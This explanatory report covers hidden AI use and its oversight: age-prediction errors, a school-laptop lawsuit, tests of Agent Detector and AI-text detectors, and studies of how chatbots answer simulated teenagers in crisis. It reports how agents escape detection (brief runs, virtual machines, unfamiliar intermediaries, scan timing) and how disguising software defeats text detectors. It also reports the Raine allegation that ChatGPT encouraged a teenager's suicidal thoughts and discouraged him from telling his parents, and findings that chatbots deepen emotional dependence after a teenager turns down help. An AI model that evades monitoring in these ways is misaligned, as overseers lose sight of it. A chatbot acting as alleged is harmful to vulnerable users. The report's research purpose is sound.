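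Suppose the 14-year-old told ChatGPT she was 19. After a few weeks of messages about school, the system might well move her to the teenage version, which should be more careful when she brings up food. No parent has to approve this or even have an account. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* points out that the software has to judge her age before any parent is involved.

OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only published figure is from *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting The Decoder summarised in March 2026. The system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases, at a time when about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Multiplying the two gives 12 million children a week, but that is probably too high, because some will have given their real age at the start and kept their protections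 regardless. The rate may also have changed since.

The errors mattered inside OpenAI because it was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* describes internal warnings that minors would probably gain access to it. OpenAI later postponed the feature indefinitely.

The system also misclassifies adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version who objected to giving up private information to get out of it. They can accept the limits or prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

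There is no published rate for how often the system mistakes adults for minors, but even a low rate would affect many people, because most users are adults. As an example with an invented error rate and share of minors, if 100 of 1,000 users were minors, the system might correctly recognise 88 of them but also mistake 5% of the 900 adults for minors. The teenage version would then have 133 users, of whom 45, or about a third, would be adults. OpenAI could catch some of the 12 missed minors by having the system classify users as minors on weaker evidence, but this would restrict more adults.

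Age prediction is harder to correct when it mistakes a teenager for an adult than when it mistakes an adult for a teenager. An adult placed in the teenage version notices the restrictions and can remove them with a selfie. A 14-year-old placed in the adult version sees nothing wrong and has no reason to report it. Her father could raise it with her if he knew about the account. Age prediction can work without his knowledge, but if it makes a mistake and he doesn't know about the account, nobody is likely to correct it.

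### The lawsuit over AI on a school laptop

In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Google over her use of its AI on a school-issued laptop. The complaint, which calls her Emma, alleges that her mental health deteriorated severely over months of use. Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) reports that she allegedly exchanged thousands of messages with Google's Gemini model. No court has ruled on the claims. According to the parents, the three parties who might have protected her each knew something different.

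The student's parents say they learned that she had access to Google's AI only in mid-March, when the school warned them that she was in danger, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026).

Emma's school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT, according to *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an AFP report published in The New Indian Express. But Emma could still use Google Search, which has a chatbot-like feature called AI Mode. School administrators elsewhere have complained that Google gave them no way to turn this feature off. It is unclear whether anyone at Emma's school realised that AI Mode was still available, or whether the school assumed that blocking the Gemini app was enough.

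Google ran the service that received Emma's messages, but that doesn't mean any employee read them. The complaint accuses the company of hastily adding AI to its school products and failing to tell parents about the risks. A Google spokesperson told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". Google also argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and attempts to get around those safeguards. One of the family's lawyers replied that Emma had been able to keep going back, so the safeguards were "obviously insufficient".

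On this account, the school's block failed even though a responsible adult had thought about AI and acted. The block covered the app by name, but students could reach a similar chatbot through a search page they needed for their work. The built-in protections did not depend on any adult knowing about the AI use, and the two sides dispute whether those protections worked.

The school's monitoring software was the safeguard that did alert Emma's parents. On 17 March it flagged a document she had written, and the school contacted her parents, who took her for emergency psychiatric care. The software reacted to the document, so nobody had to know about AI Mode. But this depended on her writing it in her school account. If she had only confided in a chatbot on her own phone, the software would have had nothing to flag. By her parents' account, the alert also came late, after months of conversations.

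The same week the parents sued, Google announced that it would turn off AI tools for students by default, but AFP reported that this did not include the AI features in Search. Google still doesn't offer schools a version of Search without AI. An executive said this is because the two are "deeply integrated". A school that rejects the AI therefore has to give up Search as well. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’*, reports that other parents have since brought a class action accusing Google of forcing students to use AI. Lawmakers have called for investigations, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026).

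Someone at a school has to turn on the tools that are now off by default, so at least one responsible adult will know that students can use them. Parents could still be unaware, as Emma's say they were.

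## Can hidden AI use be detected?

Employers, teachers and parents can detect some hidden AI use, but they have different evidence. An employer can examine network traffic and the software on a work computer. A teacher usually has only the finished essay, and a parent may have the child's phone. The employer has the best chance of detecting it, but only on computers the company manages, and even there the traces rarely show what the person used AI for.

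### What network traffic reveals

A company can compare the web addresses its staff visit with a list of known AI services. If the analyst opens her chatbot in a browser at her desk, this is the easiest way to find out. But the list has to be up to date. Microsoft's product for this purpose recognises more than 31,000 online applications, but it can't detect one missing from its catalogue, as Canale and Soulis point out.

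Traffic records have other gaps. The connections are encrypted, so a log shows which service a computer contacted, but not what the analyst typed or which program made the connection. A laptop outside the office may bypass the company's network, and an AI model that runs on the laptop sends nothing out. If the analyst uses her own phone on mobile data, the company has no record.

Encrypted chatbot traffic can still reveal what a conversation contains. Chatbots send their replies in encrypted pieces, and in one experiment that Canale and Soulis cite, researchers used the lengths of these pieces to reconstruct 27% of the replies and identify the topic of 53%. An employer who used this method to find hidden AI use would come close to reading the conversations.

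### Why an agent looks like an ordinary program

A company can also inspect the laptop. A list of installed software will probably include a commercial AI agent, but it won't include a script that the agent wrote, because nobody installed it. Security software often finds unknown programs by their behaviour. An agent seems easy to recognise this way, since it keeps contacting a remote service and runs commands on the computer between requests.

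But many harmless programs do the same. When a programmer installs a package of code, for example, the installer downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands to set them up. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but only one of them contacts an AI service. Suppose that *a* is an agent, *b* is its harmless twin, and β stands for everything a detector can observe about a program's behaviour. A detector *f* that uses nothing else must treat them alike:

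*if β(a) = β(b), then f(β(a)) = f(β(b))*

If an AI agent and an ordinary program behave identically, a detector that relies on behaviour will either flag both, which is a false alarm for the ordinary program, or miss the agent. Adding more behavioural rules doesn't help in that case. It could help with real programs, which rarely match an agent exactly because an AI service sends its replies in a distinctive rhythm. A more sophisticated detector might recognise that rhythm, but Canale and Soulis didn't test such a detector.

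### How Agent Detector combines several clues

Their own tool, Agent Detector, looks for behaviour together with identity. It runs on Windows laptops once an hour and checks whether any program is connected to one of the AI services in its 184-entry catalogue. A few AI companies publish internet addresses that they use only for AI, and the tool recognises their services by those addresses. For the rest, it checks the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up website names.

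A connection alone could mean only that a program sends questions to an AI model, so the tool then checks whether the program has also started a shell, which is software that carries out typed commands. A program that does both is probably an agent. The tool also looks for settings files, installed products and signs of recent use, and it can identify 39 products by name. It never reads prompts, replies or the contents of files.

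The tool does not cover web browsers, which its designers leave to network controls, so it would miss the analyst's original chatbot conversation. It might find the agent she later installed to speed up her loan assessments, but the script the agent wrote would be harder to detect because it has no product name and leaves almost nothing behind when it stops.

### What the test found

Canale and Soulis tested the tool on one laptop, with programs they had written or chosen for the purpose. Twelve were synthetic agents, which contacted real AI services with invalid passwords and ran harmless commands. Three were AI components, such as a program that queries a model but can't act on the computer. The other nine were harmless workloads, three of them twins of the agents. They ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's access rights and compared the tool with three simpler methods:

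| Method | Agents detected (of 12) | AI components detected (of 3) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of programs that run scripts | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. The first method was bound to fail because none of the synthetic agents had a product name.

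Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its accuracy. An agent counted as detected if the tool found it in most of five runs, and the tool found two of the agents in only three runs. The researchers also corrected the tool after earlier versions failed on some of the same programs, so those programs are no longer an independent test. The tool raised no false alarms in nine attempts, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about one in three, even if the nine were typical of what people run at work.

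The timing of a scan matters even more. In the main test, the tool scanned each agent within seconds of its start, while the computer still had the name of the contacted service stored. In a separate experiment with four services that don't have their own addresses, the tool could not identify any connection after about five minutes, although all the agents were still connected. An hourly scan would usually miss agents like these.

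Another experiment used an agent that connected only intermittently, to a service with its own addresses. The tool scanned at 40 random moments and detected the agent in 15 of them (37.5%). If the agent worked all day, eight hourly scans would have about a 98% chance of detecting it at least once (1 − 0.625⁸), assuming the scans were independent.

If the analyst's script runs for ten minutes each morning, an hourly scan has a one-in-six chance of running during that time and perhaps a three-in-eight chance of then noticing the script, so the chance of detecting it is about 6% a day. If the scans came at random times, the chance of detecting it at least once would grow over several weeks. But if both the scan and the script follow fixed timetables, the scan could miss the script every day.

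The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar intermediary. These results show what such a tool can and can't detect, but not how often it would succeed across a company, because they come from imitation agents on one computer.

### Notifying the user instead of blocking the agent

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it notifies the user but doesn't block the agent. A window lists the detected AI tools, shows which ones the company hasn't approved and links to the company's AI policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window, which reappears whenever a scan finds the agent again.

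Canale and Soulis argue that blocking would push people towards personal devices and web pages, where the company would know even less. They also think most people who use unapproved agents mean well and often don't know a policy exists. That fits the older study of IT standards, in which 80% of the employees who broke the standards didn't realise it. Microsoft, by contrast, offers a tool that finds agents while staff "are not notified or affected".

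The notice is a sensible idea, but the test measured only how well the tool finds agents, not whether people stop using them or tell their managers. The tool sends its findings to the company's security records. Unless somebody passes them on to the lending manager, she won't know about the analyst's use of an agent when she reads the next memo.

Scanning for agents is surveillance even when people are notified. The tool collects little in each scan, but hourly findings add up to a record of when someone works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise employers in Europe to assume they need a formal assessment of the privacy risks. In France, a company with at least 50 employees must also consult its works council before introducing this kind of monitoring.

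### Can a teacher tell from the finished work?

A teacher marking an essay has no network log or list of software to show whether the student used AI. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues tested whether markers could recognise AI-written answers without such evidence (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They created 33 fake student accounts at the University of Reading in England and submitted 63 unedited answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to online psychology exams. The markers didn't know about the study.

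Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI submissions and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The AI submissions scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real students' work. The university's exam systems had no AI detector, although some markers ran suspicious answers through online ones. Their department had told them to look for answers that seemed too good to be true or that cited irrelevant sources. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since both the models and the detectors have changed.

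In a 2024 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), two-thirds of American teachers said they regularly used AI detectors, which estimate from a text's wording whether an AI system wrote it.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on summaries of academic articles. They included 306 summaries from 2013 to 2015, which were almost certainly written by people. They then had an AI model polish each summary and write a new one from the full article.

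| Version of the 2013–15 summaries | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |

These results are much better than the Reading markers'. But when the researchers ran the AI versions through software that disguises AI writing, both detectors missed at least 96% of them. A student determined to hide AI use can therefore probably do so, while one who openly uses AI to tidy up a paragraph may well be flagged.

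Karr and colleagues treat the flags on polished summaries as a risk to honest writers. For a teacher who only wants to know whether a student used AI, those flags are correct. The mistake would be to conclude that the student didn't do the work, because the score can't distinguish between a student's argument in AI's wording and an essay that is entirely AI's. (The AI model had also been asked to improve the prose, which goes further than correcting the grammar.)

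Even false-alarm rates this low matter when a university checks a lot of work. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found that Pangram and GPTZero rarely labelled human essays as AI. The detectors made more mistakes when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use, and still more when the researchers considered all the essays in one person's application. For example, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays, an honest applicant who submits five has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag.

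Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, says its false-alarm rate is below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Washington State University cancelled its contract for AI detection in February 2026. Its detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and a university memo described in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) estimated that almost 1,500 had been wrongly flagged, assuming a 1% false-alarm rate. This estimate is not a count of students who were wrongly accused. *Detectors Out* also reports that a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

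How much a teacher should trust a detector's flag depends on whether dishonest students disguise their AI use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are entirely AI-written, and the detector catches 84% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 84 AI essays and 9 honest ones, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If all 100 dishonest students disguise their essays and the detector catches only 4%, it flags 4 AI essays and the same 9 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

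A flag is therefore a reason to ask questions, but weak grounds for punishment. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and editing history, and asking the student to explain the work. The lending manager could similarly ask her analyst to talk her through the client's income, which would also test whether the assessment is any good.

### What a parent can find on a child's phone

A parent can check the apps, browser history and hours of use on a child's phone, but a chatbot inside an ordinary search page may not stand out. Monitoring through a home router has the same weaknesses as monitoring an office network, and a child can bypass it by switching to mobile data. A parent who finds a chatbot still won't know what the child uses it for.

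To learn that, he would have to read her messages or install software that copies them or scans them for signs of danger. Such software can work, as the school's did in the North Carolina case, but it can only scan what it has access to.

Children may also volunteer less to parents who monitor them. Research on what teenagers tell their parents suggests this, but most of it is about parents' questions and rules, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of monitoring software.

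The 14-year-old's father has little to lose on this subject, because she tells him nothing about it now. But she may tell him other things, and she could stop if she discovers that he has been secretly reading her messages. He would also find it awkward to use what he learned in secret, since he could hardly ask about lunch without her wondering how he knew. If he tells her about the software first, she may move the conversation to another device. Even so, telling her first seems better unless he already has reason to think she is in danger, because it gives her a chance to tell him herself.

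### What companies do with the systems they discover

Finding hidden technology leaves a company with a decision about what to do next. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner, in *Leaving the Shadow*, studied this before chatbots were common. They interviewed 35 people from various industries and compiled profiles of 27 shadow IT systems that had come to light. The systems met one of four fates, which could apply equally well to the analyst's script:

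| Outcome | What it would mean for the script |
|---|---|
| Phase-out: the company stops using the system and doesn't replace it | The analyst goes back to assessing applications by hand |
| Replacement: another system takes over the task | The company buys an approved tool for loan assessments |
| IT-managed: the IT department takes over the system | The IT department secures the script, runs it and keeps its logs |
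| Business-managed: the department that created it keeps it openly | The lending team keeps the script, and the manager agrees to oversee it |

Fürstenau and colleagues found that companies dropped or replaced systems because of technical and social weaknesses. A system might use outdated technology or connect badly with the company's other software. It might also depend on one employee who could leave without documenting it. The analyst's script is an extreme case of this dependence, because even she doesn't know how it works. Since the company can't stop assessing loans, it seems most likely to replace the script.

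The researchers also expected the company's circumstances to affect the decision. For example, they expected a system to be harder to remove if many departments use it, and staff to be more willing to hand one over to an IT department they trust. That trust matters for detection because the analyst's colleagues have less reason to show the IT department their own scripts if its first act is to punish her.

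Companies often discovered these systems during a reorganisation or a big IT project, or because the system had broken down. The sample leaves out any that nobody discovered. Unlike most of the 27 systems, a personal chatbot account can't be taken over by the IT department, which can only forbid it or offer the analyst a company account.

### Bans, approved tools and amnesties

The quickest response is to forbid AI, as Samsung did in 2023 after employees uploaded confidential source code to a chatbot. Surveys suggest that many workers would ignore a ban. In UpGuard's *The State of Shadow AI*, 45% of workers said they find ways around blocks on applications. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily* cites a Software AG survey in which 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools even if their employer banned them.

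TechRadar's article concludes that "blanket bans fail", which is stronger than these figures justify. If 46% would carry on, a ban might still stop a good many of the others, and for a company worried about client data that would be a real gain. But those who carry on have a new reason to keep quiet. (UpGuard sells security products, and what people say they would do after a ban may differ from what they actually do.)

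An approved tool gives people a permitted way to do the same work, but it has to be good enough to replace the one they already use. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells clinical software, surveyed 518 hospital staff and administrators in December 2025. EMARKETER reports that half of those who had used unapproved AI did so to work faster, and about a third said approved tools were missing or lacked the features they wanted. Among the more experienced users of unapproved AI, 23% said it worked better than the approved tools. Buying a licence for everyone might not persuade that group to switch. The survey collected people's stated reasons but didn't test whether a better tool would change what they do.

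Approval can also take too long. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, is quoted in TechTarget on this problem. He thinks that procedures made for predictive AI, which assess one use at a time, don't work for generative AI, and that staff demand calls for much faster deployment. People who request software often don't know it contains AI, according to Jason Adams of UC Davis Health in Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of ‘shadow AI’*.

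An employer could also offer an amnesty, which lets people admit to past use without punishment, and there is a good argument for combining it with detection. In the earlier example, being caught was twice as bad for a worker as admitting to AI use, so hiding it was the better choice as long as the chance of being caught was below 50%. An amnesty that makes admitting half as bad lowers that threshold to 25%, and better detection makes the chance of being caught more likely to exceed it. But for an analyst who uses a chatbot on her own phone, that chance is close to zero whatever the company installs on her laptop. She has little reason to tell her manager unless doing so does her almost no harm, or gets her something she wants, such as a better tool.

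## Can an AI system get the user to involve a responsible person?

An AI system can suggest that a user tell someone, and in tests general-purpose chatbots usually pointed a teenager in crisis towards help. Researchers or other AI models played the teenagers, so the tests can't show whether a real teenager would then tell anyone. But unlike parental controls, this approach can work when the responsible person has never heard of the chatbot.

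When the 14-year-old writes that she has stopped eating lunch, the chatbot is the only other party to the conversation. The provider can alert her father only if she and he have linked their accounts, and 920 of the 1,000 teenagers in the earlier example had not linked theirs with a parent's.

A chatbot should therefore respond as though nobody else is watching. If it leaves the problem to the girl's father and he doesn't know about it, she may get no help at all, whereas encouraging her to talk to him only adds an unnecessary sentence if he already knows.

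### From the first sign to the follow-up

One workable method has five steps. It draws on OpenAI's rules for teenagers and on the criteria for testing chatbot safety that Mock, Chen and colleagues developed with 12 clinicians (*SAFE-Teen*, 2026).

1. Look for signs that the user depends on a responsible person. The girl mentions homework, a lunch table and a father asleep across the hall. These don't prove that she is a minor, but asking "is there anyone you could talk to?" does an adult no harm either.
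2. Judge the stakes. Practising French verbs requires no adult. Skipping lunch for weeks does, though perhaps not at one in the morning. Immediate danger calls for the emergency services or a crisis line straight away. If a teenager hints at suicide or self-harm, the chatbot should ask about immediate safety, intentions, recent injuries and available support.
3. Ask whom the user could tell. An open question lets the girl name an aunt or the school nurse, and it lets another child explain that home isn't safe.
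4. Help with the first words. A teenager may be willing to tell someone but have no idea how to begin, and a short draft message gives her something to send or change.
5. Return to the subject later. A day or so afterwards, the chatbot can ask whether she spoke to anyone and how it went. This works only if it keeps some record of earlier chats.

OpenAI has already built something like the fourth step for adults. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) raised the idea of one-click messages to friends or family, with suggested wording to make the conversation "less daunting". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name someone the company may notify in a crisis. Before any notification, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person and offers conversation starters.

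Parents seem to want a similar approach. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents 12 short exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, the child asked about climbing onto the roof to see the stars better, and it was unclear whether the child understood the danger. Parents wanted the chatbot to explore unclear intentions like this and to defer to human support. The researchers didn't interview children, who might prefer a chatbot that simply answers the question.

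### A teenager who says "don't tell me to talk to my parents"

Suppose the girl writes that she hasn't eaten lunch for three weeks and adds, "don't tell me to talk to my parents." The chatbot could tell her to do it anyway, but she might well close the app. It could also agree and say that she can always talk to it instead, which sounds kind but leaves her without anyone who can eat with her.

A better reply would accept her limit for now and keep asking: "Okay, I won't start there. Three weeks is a long time to go without lunch, though. Are you eating at other times? And what do you think would happen if they knew?"

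She answers that she eats dinner, and that her dad would "call the school and make it a whole thing". So she objects to the phone call, and may not mind her father knowing she is hungry. The chatbot can ask whether anyone else would handle it better. If she can't think of anyone, it can suggest a message that addresses the phone call: "Dad, I've been skipping lunch because of some stuff with the girls at my table. Please don't call the school yet. Can we work out what to do together?"

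If she considers the quarrel private, the draft can leave it out and mention only the food. A message that asks for help and sets a condition also fits the research Tilton-Weaver and Marshall review. In that research, teenagers told their parents more when they wanted help and less when they feared unwanted control.

If she replies "maybe", the chatbot should leave the draft with her and talk about something else. The next night it can ask once whether she sent it and, if not, what got in the way. If she says she has stopped eating dinner too, or that she fainted in gym class, it should be much blunter and tell her that she needs an adult's help today.

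She may also ask the chatbot to promise that nobody will find out. It shouldn't promise, because its provider may send her father a safety alert if their accounts are linked. According to research that Mock and colleagues cite, adolescents often fear that if they tell a healthcare provider something, the provider will call their parents. An honest answer could make the girl more guarded. But if she relied on a false promise and her father then got an alert, she would have good reason not to confide in anyone again.

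### When the parent is the danger

A 15-year-old boy writes to an AI system that his stepfather hits him. Telling him to talk to his parents would be bad advice, and telling him to talk to just his mum may be too, if she would confront the stepfather while the boy is in the house.

Under the SAFE-Teen criteria, a chatbot should acknowledge the boy's concern without blaming him, check whether he is in immediate danger, and suggest a realistic way to get protection. It should recognize that some adults or services may be unsafe or unavailable. It shouldn't make him responsible for confronting his stepfather or rescuing anyone else.

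The boy needs a trusted adult, meaning any adult a young user can safely turn to, not necessarily a parent. The chatbot could ask whether he feels safe with a particular relative, teacher or doctor. It should also explain what might happen next, since American teachers, for example, generally have to report suspected abuse. If he can't think of anyone, a child-protection helpline may be the best place to start. The draft message also needs care, because his stepfather may check his phone.

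The chatbot can't verify any of this. A girl who fears losing her phone and a boy who fears a beating might both write "you can't tell my dad", so the chatbot should ask what would happen if he found out before it suggests someone to tell. If it wrongly treats a strict father as dangerous, his daughter may talk to her aunt instead, leaving him unaware when he might have been the best person to help. But sending a child to an abuser for protection would be a far worse mistake.

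### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The principles, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), commit ChatGPT to putting teenagers' safety first, promoting real-world support, treating teenagers like teenagers, and being transparent.

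Under these principles, ChatGPT should encourage a teenager to seek trusted offline support when a conversation becomes risky, and urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line when the danger is imminent. OpenAI also tells the model to take extra care with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Knutsson (2025), in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, reports that ChatGPT should avoid advice that helps teenagers hide risky behaviour from their caregivers. So if the girl asked how to make it look as though she had eaten her lunch, ChatGPT should decline and encourage her to tell someone.

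OpenAI has since updated the rules. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk with anyone under 18. It also shouldn't lead them to rely on it emotionally or suggest that it is conscious or can feel things. These limits support the advice about offline help, because a teenager who thinks the chatbot cares about her may see less need to tell anyone else.

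Neither announcement explains what ChatGPT should do when a teenager refuses to involve anyone, how often it should try again, or whom it should suggest when a parent is dangerous. The rules for teenagers also apply only if OpenAI identifies the user as a teenager, from a stated age or through age prediction. However, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes guiding users of any age towards friends, family or a professional when appropriate.

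OpenAI calls the under-18 principles its "intended model behavior", but critics quoted by Knutsson point out that written rules don't prove what a model does. For example, earlier versions of the Model Spec banned excessive agreeableness, but models still mirrored users in harmful ways. OpenAI now publishes results of under-18 tests on sensitive content, including self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. A model could do well on these tests by withholding harmful content, without ever asking a teenager who they could tell.

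Anthropic restricts its chatbot, Claude, to adults. A news report, *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage*, describes plans at both companies to identify minors. OpenAI plans to give them a more protective version of its chatbot. An adults-only service has to remove a 14-year-old if it identifies her. This protects her from that chatbot but doesn't tell her father about the lunches. If the service doesn't identify her, she gets a chatbot meant for adults. An adults-only policy therefore makes it more important for the chatbot to respond to signs that a user depends on a parent, whatever age the user has given.

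### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

In the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot and a teenager, the parents allege that the chatbot did the opposite of what these rules require. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project. They also allege that it dissuaded him from telling them about those thoughts, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article about the case.

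*OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, such as easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others and put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By late July a judge had begun planning how the litigation would proceed. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

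If the allegation is true, it also shows a weakness in how researchers test chatbots. A chatbot can give a teenager a crisis line number and, a few messages later, advise him not to tell his mother. A test that checks only whether the chatbot gave the number would count that conversation as a success.

### How chatbots respond to simulated teenagers

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, tested 25 of the most visited chatbots. One researcher posed as a teenager and had three conversations with each chatbot, 75 in total, in situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

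| What the chatbot did | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |
| Gave a clinically appropriate response | 83% | 22% |

The companion chatbots recognised that the teenager needed care in 18 conversations but gave a referral in only five, so at least 13 times they recognised the need without saying where to get care. The chatbots in this study date from the first half of 2025 at the latest, and newer ones may do better. The referral rate counts any specific resource, such as a helpline, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot suggested telling a parent.

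The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* finds that chatbots have become better at responding to plain statements about suicide. Most provide crisis resources when a simulated teenager raises the subject. They have more difficulty with indirect hints, as SAFE-Teen, published in November 2026, shows.

Mock and colleagues created 983 variants of 106 situations written by clinicians. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, adapting its messages to each reply. Each conversation lasted up to 20 exchanges. Another model scored the replies against 22 safety criteria. The researchers ran the conversations with and without a "teen-aware" prompt, a hidden instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence.

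| Criteria | Failure rate without the teen-aware prompt | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 criteria | 43% | 25% |
| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

These figures are shares of the criteria that applied, not of whole conversations. The prompt greatly reduced emotional dependence, which it specifically mentioned, but made no difference to how well the chatbot picked up indirect signs of suicide risk. Telling a chatbot that a user is 14 evidently doesn't help it recognize these signs, and if it misses them, nothing prompts it to ask whom she could tell.

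The researchers also tested what happens when a teenager turns down help. Whenever a chatbot suggested outside support, such as telling a parent, they continued the conversation in two copies, one where the teenager agreed and one where the teenager declined. Any later differences could therefore be traced to the teenager's answer. For more than 90% of the chatbots, declining led to more failures on emotional dependence. A girl who says "don't tell me to talk to my parents" is therefore more likely to get a reply that draws her closer to the chatbot.

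Without the teen-aware prompt, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse also rose after the teenager objected to a refusal, by 10 to 12 percentage points. Long conversations may be a separate problem, since Mock and colleagues cite research in which chatbots seemed to get worse at detecting suicidal thoughts as a conversation went on. The 14-year-old has been talking to her chatbot for a month, far longer than any conversation in this test.

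One limit of the study is that an AI model played the teenager. Clinicians compared two models for the role and rated the one the researchers chose "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments. The researchers also connected to the chatbots through the companies' interfaces for software developers, so the results may not reflect every protection in a product such as ChatGPT for Teens.

### Suggesting, agreeing and telling

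For the 14-year-old to get help this way, the chatbot has to suggest telling someone, and she has to agree and then do it. Researchers have measured only the suggestion, and they usually count any source of help, not just a responsible person. Some studies measure something else. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested whether 10 therapy and companion bots would endorse harmful ideas proposed by fictional teenagers, which a bot could refuse to do without ever mentioning an adult.

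Some of the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen agreed to get help, but only because the researchers had instructed the model playing them to agree. SAFE-Teen doesn't show how many real teenagers would agree, or whether they would then tell a parent.

Surveys suggest that many users who agree to involve a responsible person would not do it. In the FOSI and Common Sense Media results, far more children said they could tell a parent about a problem online than had told an adult about one.

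A simple calculation shows how much depends on the missing figure. In the earlier example, safety alerts brought useful help to about 4.5% of teenagers in danger. A suggestion in the chat needs no linked account:

*chatbot suggests telling a parent (0.73) × teenager does it (p) × parent responds well (0.8)*

The result is higher than 4.5% if *p* is more than about 8%. The 0.73 is generous because it is the rate at which the general assistants in Brewster and colleagues' study referred teenagers to any resource, not just a parent. If chatbots suggested a parent in only 20% of conversations, *p* would have to be above 28%. Teenagers who would have told a parent anyway shouldn't count towards *p*. Prompting could plausibly help more teenagers than alerts do now, but nobody can be confident of this until someone measures *p*.

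A provider could randomly give some teenagers a general suggestion to talk to someone and give others a draft message as well, then ask both groups a week later whether they had told anyone. The answers would be self-reported, but comparing them would show whether the draft message makes a difference.

The girl could also tell her father about the lunches without mentioning the chatbot. That might be enough to get her eating again. But he still couldn't oversee the chatbot, and he wouldn't know what she told it next.

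### Suggesting disclosure at work

At the lending company, the manager needs to know that the analyst is using AI. The chatbot can easily spot signs that someone else should be told, because the analyst has pasted in another person's financial records and asked for help with a memo. It can't tell whether her company allows this, but it can answer her question and add: "This looks like a client's file. Does your company let you share client data with this tool? Whoever signs the memo may also want to know which parts I drafted."

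By then the file has left the company, so the reminder can prevent only later uploads, but it can still improve this memo. If she is willing, the chatbot could suggest a line such as "I used an AI chatbot to draft the section on income and checked the figures against the bank statements", which she should include only if she did check them. Riedl's review suggests that such a line may also harm her reputation less than simply admitting that she used AI, because it explains what she did herself.

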